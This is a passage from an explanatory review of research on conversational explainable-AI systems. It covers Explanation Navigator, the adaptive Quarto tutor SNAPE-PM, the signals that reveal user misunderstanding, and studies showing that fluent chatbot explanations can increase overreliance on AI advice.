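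They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual and an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot. An ICE plot shows how the output for one person would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same. For the refused loan applicant, the curve for her risk score would be flat at "refuse" up to 75 and jump to "approve" at 76.

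An ICE plot doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the current result, but all nine people tried to work this out from the shape of the curves. One reasoned that the feature with the steepest curve "affected the current result the most". Seven also assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important.

Seeing all three explanations on one screen didn't reliably correct these mistakes. The interviewees tended to settle on one explanation and treat the others as confirmation, or ignore them if they seemed to disagree. They then used a simple chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation, but often still made the same mistakes. These results are discouraging for Xuan and Sokol's proposal, made a year earlier, to cover one explanation's gaps with another. The interviewees had the missing information but didn't know that their original reading was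 wrong.

Explanation Navigator therefore deals with the mistake first. For each question, it

1. identifies what the user wants to know,
2. compares this with a stored description of the explanation on the screen, which covers its purpose, how it works and what it can't show,
3. tells the user, if there is a mismatch, that the explanation can't answer the question and why, and
4. shows another explanation that can, and says why it is suitable.

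If the explanation on the screen contains the answer, the chatbot gives it. A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, but ordinary programs calculate the explanations, which reduces the risk of invented figures.

Suppose someone looking at an ICE plot asks which feature mattered most. The chatbot explains that the plot varies one feature at a time, so it can't measure how much each one contributed to this result. It then shows a feature attribution.

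### Testing Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. About half saw feature attributions and the rest saw ICE plots. Within each half, one group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. A second group also used a limited chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third group also used the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants.

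Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Explanation only | Limited chatbot | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: correct about what it contained | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature attribution: correct about what it left out | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
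| ICE plot: correct about what it left out | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Average time to complete the study | 10.1 minutes | 15.7 minutes | 16.2 minutes |

With ICE plots, the full chatbot also improved accuracy on what the explanation contained, by 13.4 percentage points over the explanation alone. The paper's overall scores for feature attributions (49.3%, 61.5% and 76.0%) don't quite match the totals implied by its separate scores (about 44%, 62% and 72%), but the order is the same.

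People who used the full chatbot did better both on questions the explanation could answer and on questions it couldn't. This means they weren't just choosing "cannot tell" for everything after hearing many times that an explanation couldn't answer their question. If they had been, they would have done worse on the questions it could answer.

The comparison between the two chatbots is the most informative because people spent almost the same time on both. People were better at recognising the limits of the original explanation when they were also shown where the answer could be found than when they were only told about those limits. Xuan and colleagues suggest that contrasting the two explanations makes the purpose of each clearer.

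The comparison with no chatbot is harder to interpret because participants without one spent about six minutes less on the study. The trial also didn't test a chatbot that did only step 4, so the evidence that step 4 alone isn't enough comes from the nine interviews. Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the gaps, minutes after practising.

Participants didn't rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand with either chatbot. A bank that relied on customer ratings would therefore have missed most of the improvement. Customers who don't ask anything would be another problem, because this chatbot can only find a mistake that shows up in a question.

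### Building an explanation together

Other systems look for subtler signs that the user doesn't understand. Many of them draw on a 2021 paper by Rohlfing and colleagues, which describes an explanation as something two parties build together. The person explaining adapts to the listener, and the listener's reactions help determine what comes next.

*SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) applied this idea to a program that adjusts its user model as it explains. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a more elaborate version that teaches the board game Quarto, in which your opponent chooses the piece you must place. The program displays one short message at a time. The user can click a happy or unhappy smiley, type a question, or do nothing.

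The program estimates how well the user understands each fact about the game. It also estimates four more general things:

- **Expertise** goes up when the user often clicks the happy smiley.
- **Cognitive load**, meaning how hard the user's working memory is having to work, goes up when the user types more slowly and deletes more than usual.
- **Attentiveness** goes down when the user stops reacting.
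- **Cooperativeness** goes up when the user types questions.

After each message, the program decides whether to introduce a new fact, return to an old one or answer a question, and how to word it. For example, it can state a new rule directly or compare it with chess. If the user's expertise is $E$ (from 0 to 1) and the fact's complexity is $c$ (from 1 to 3), it predicts these levels of understanding:

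$$U_{\text{statement}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{0.5E}{c}\right)\qquad U_{\text{comparison}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{E^2}{c}\right)$$

For a simple fact ($c=1$) and an experienced player ($E=0.8$), the formulas predict 0.70 for the statement and 0.82 for the comparison. For a novice ($E=0.2$), they predict 0.55 and 0.52. They favour comparisons when expertise is above 0.5. The designers based the formulas on their assumption that comparisons with other games help experts and confuse novices, not on measurements of what people understood.

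*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) reports a trial with 199 people. One group saw each fact once and couldn't react. A second group used a version of the program that adapted only to its estimates of which facts each person knew, and a third used the full program. Everyone then took a 32-item test on the game.

Only the full program produced significantly higher scores than the fixed explanation (p = 0.028 for general understanding and 0.036 for deeper understanding). The scores of the two adaptive versions didn't differ significantly from each other, so this result doesn't establish that the four extra estimates were worth adding. Both adaptive versions also took about 147 messages, compared with 80 for the fixed explanation, so repeating some of the facts to everyone might have helped as much.

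The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they had understood. People found the adaptive versions easier to control but the fixed explanation more consistent. The full program sometimes put off answering a question because it had calculated that the user wasn't ready for the answer. It didn't tell the user why, which must have been frustrating.

### Which signals reveal a misunderstanding

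Smileys and typing speed are easy to collect, but they don't show what someone has misunderstood. The table compares them with other signals a system could use.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | What the user wants to know, and sometimes a false assumption | Users don't ask about mistakes they haven't noticed |
| Quiz question | Whether the user can apply the explanation | Users can guess, and may resent the test |
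| Restating the point | The user's own version, including any error | Users can repeat words they don't understand |
| "I understand", or a happy smiley | Whether the user feels ready to go on | Users may be wrong or just polite |
| Pauses and deletions | Possible difficulty | The user may be distracted or a careful typist |
| Gaze and nods | Whether the user is paying attention | People can nod along to something they have misunderstood |

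The last three share a limitation. Robrecht and colleagues use an account of conversation in which a listener's feedback can show that the listener is present, has taken in the words, understands them, and has some attitude towards them. Looking at the speaker is good evidence that the listener is present and some evidence that they have taken in the words, but a system cannot reliably infer understanding from it.

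There is little evidence of how accurate that guess would be. In data from an earlier version of the Quarto program, people who considered themselves experts gave more positive feedback, but negative feedback was unrelated to expertise. Neither result shows how often a smiley matched what the person had understood. The developers chose typing behaviour because other studies had linked it to cognitive load. The program doesn't use gaze or nods.

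For quiz questions, a bank can at least use knowledge tracing to calculate how much each answer reveals about a customer's understanding. It would need to know how often customers guess correctly or get wrong something they understand, which it could estimate from their answers.

Follow-up questions can also be informative. In the Explanation Navigator trial, 77.5% of the questions people asked went beyond what their explanation could show. A language model classified the questions, so the figure is approximate, and many participants may have asked only because the study required it.

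Asking people to restate the point may reveal the most. The nine interviewees had to describe how they reached each answer, so the researchers learned that people were judging importance by the steepness of a curve. A wrong quiz answer wouldn't have shown that. But a person conducted those interviews, and a chatbot would have to recognise the faulty reasoning itself.

### Conversations that persuade

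Letting users steer an explanation can improve their understanding even if the system doesn't adapt to their reactions. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, taught 200 members of the public how a model predicted people's incomes. Half could choose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. The others saw all the same answers in a written report. Afterwards, those who could choose questions were significantly better at predicting the model's decisions (p < 0.004).

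In free conversation, the chatbot may also misinterpret the user. Someone who asks "What if the glucose was 50?" and then "What if it was 105?" expects the chatbot to interpret "it" as the glucose. *SimXAI* (2026) describes an improved conversational layer for TalkToModel, an existing chatbot that explains predictions. Over 30 sessions, users' accuracy on the questions they felt able to answer rose from 59.0% to 92.1%. This is a large gain from changing only how the system converses, but the test was small.

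But a chatbot that is better at conversation may also be more persuasive. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation. Others could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, through a chatbot with scripted options, or through a GPT-4 chatbot that let them type freely.

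| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Average time | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

People who used the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long as people who got no explanation, but made about equally good decisions. When the AI disagreed with their right answers, they gave up nearly all of them. Each person saw only about three pieces of wrong advice, so the individual scores are rough, but the difference between the GPT-4 chatbot and the dashboard was statistically significant, while the difference between the scripted chatbot and the dashboard was not. Much of the overreliance therefore came with the explanations,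 whether or not people got them through a conversation.

The paper's abstract reports that the conversational interface improved understanding, but the hypothesis tests don't support this. People's ratings of their own understanding didn't differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots. An objective measure compared the three features people considered most important with the model's ranking. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this measure than everyone else who had explanations.

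He and colleagues suspect that a fluent conversation makes people feel they understand a system in depth when they don't. They also tried a scripted chatbot that compared the AI's reasons with participants' reasons for their own first decision. It was meant to make people think more critically, but participants kept only 26% of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, about the same as with the ordinary scripted version.

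None of these chatbots made people show what they had understood before they decided. After explaining the refusal, the bank could ask the applicant whether 18 accounts paid on time would have been enough, even with the same risk score. If she says no, she probably thinks she must improve both figures, and the chatbot can correct that. If she says yes, she may have guessed, and she still hasn't shown that she could tell a good decision from a bad one. Testing that would take a different question, such as what the rule ignores about her.
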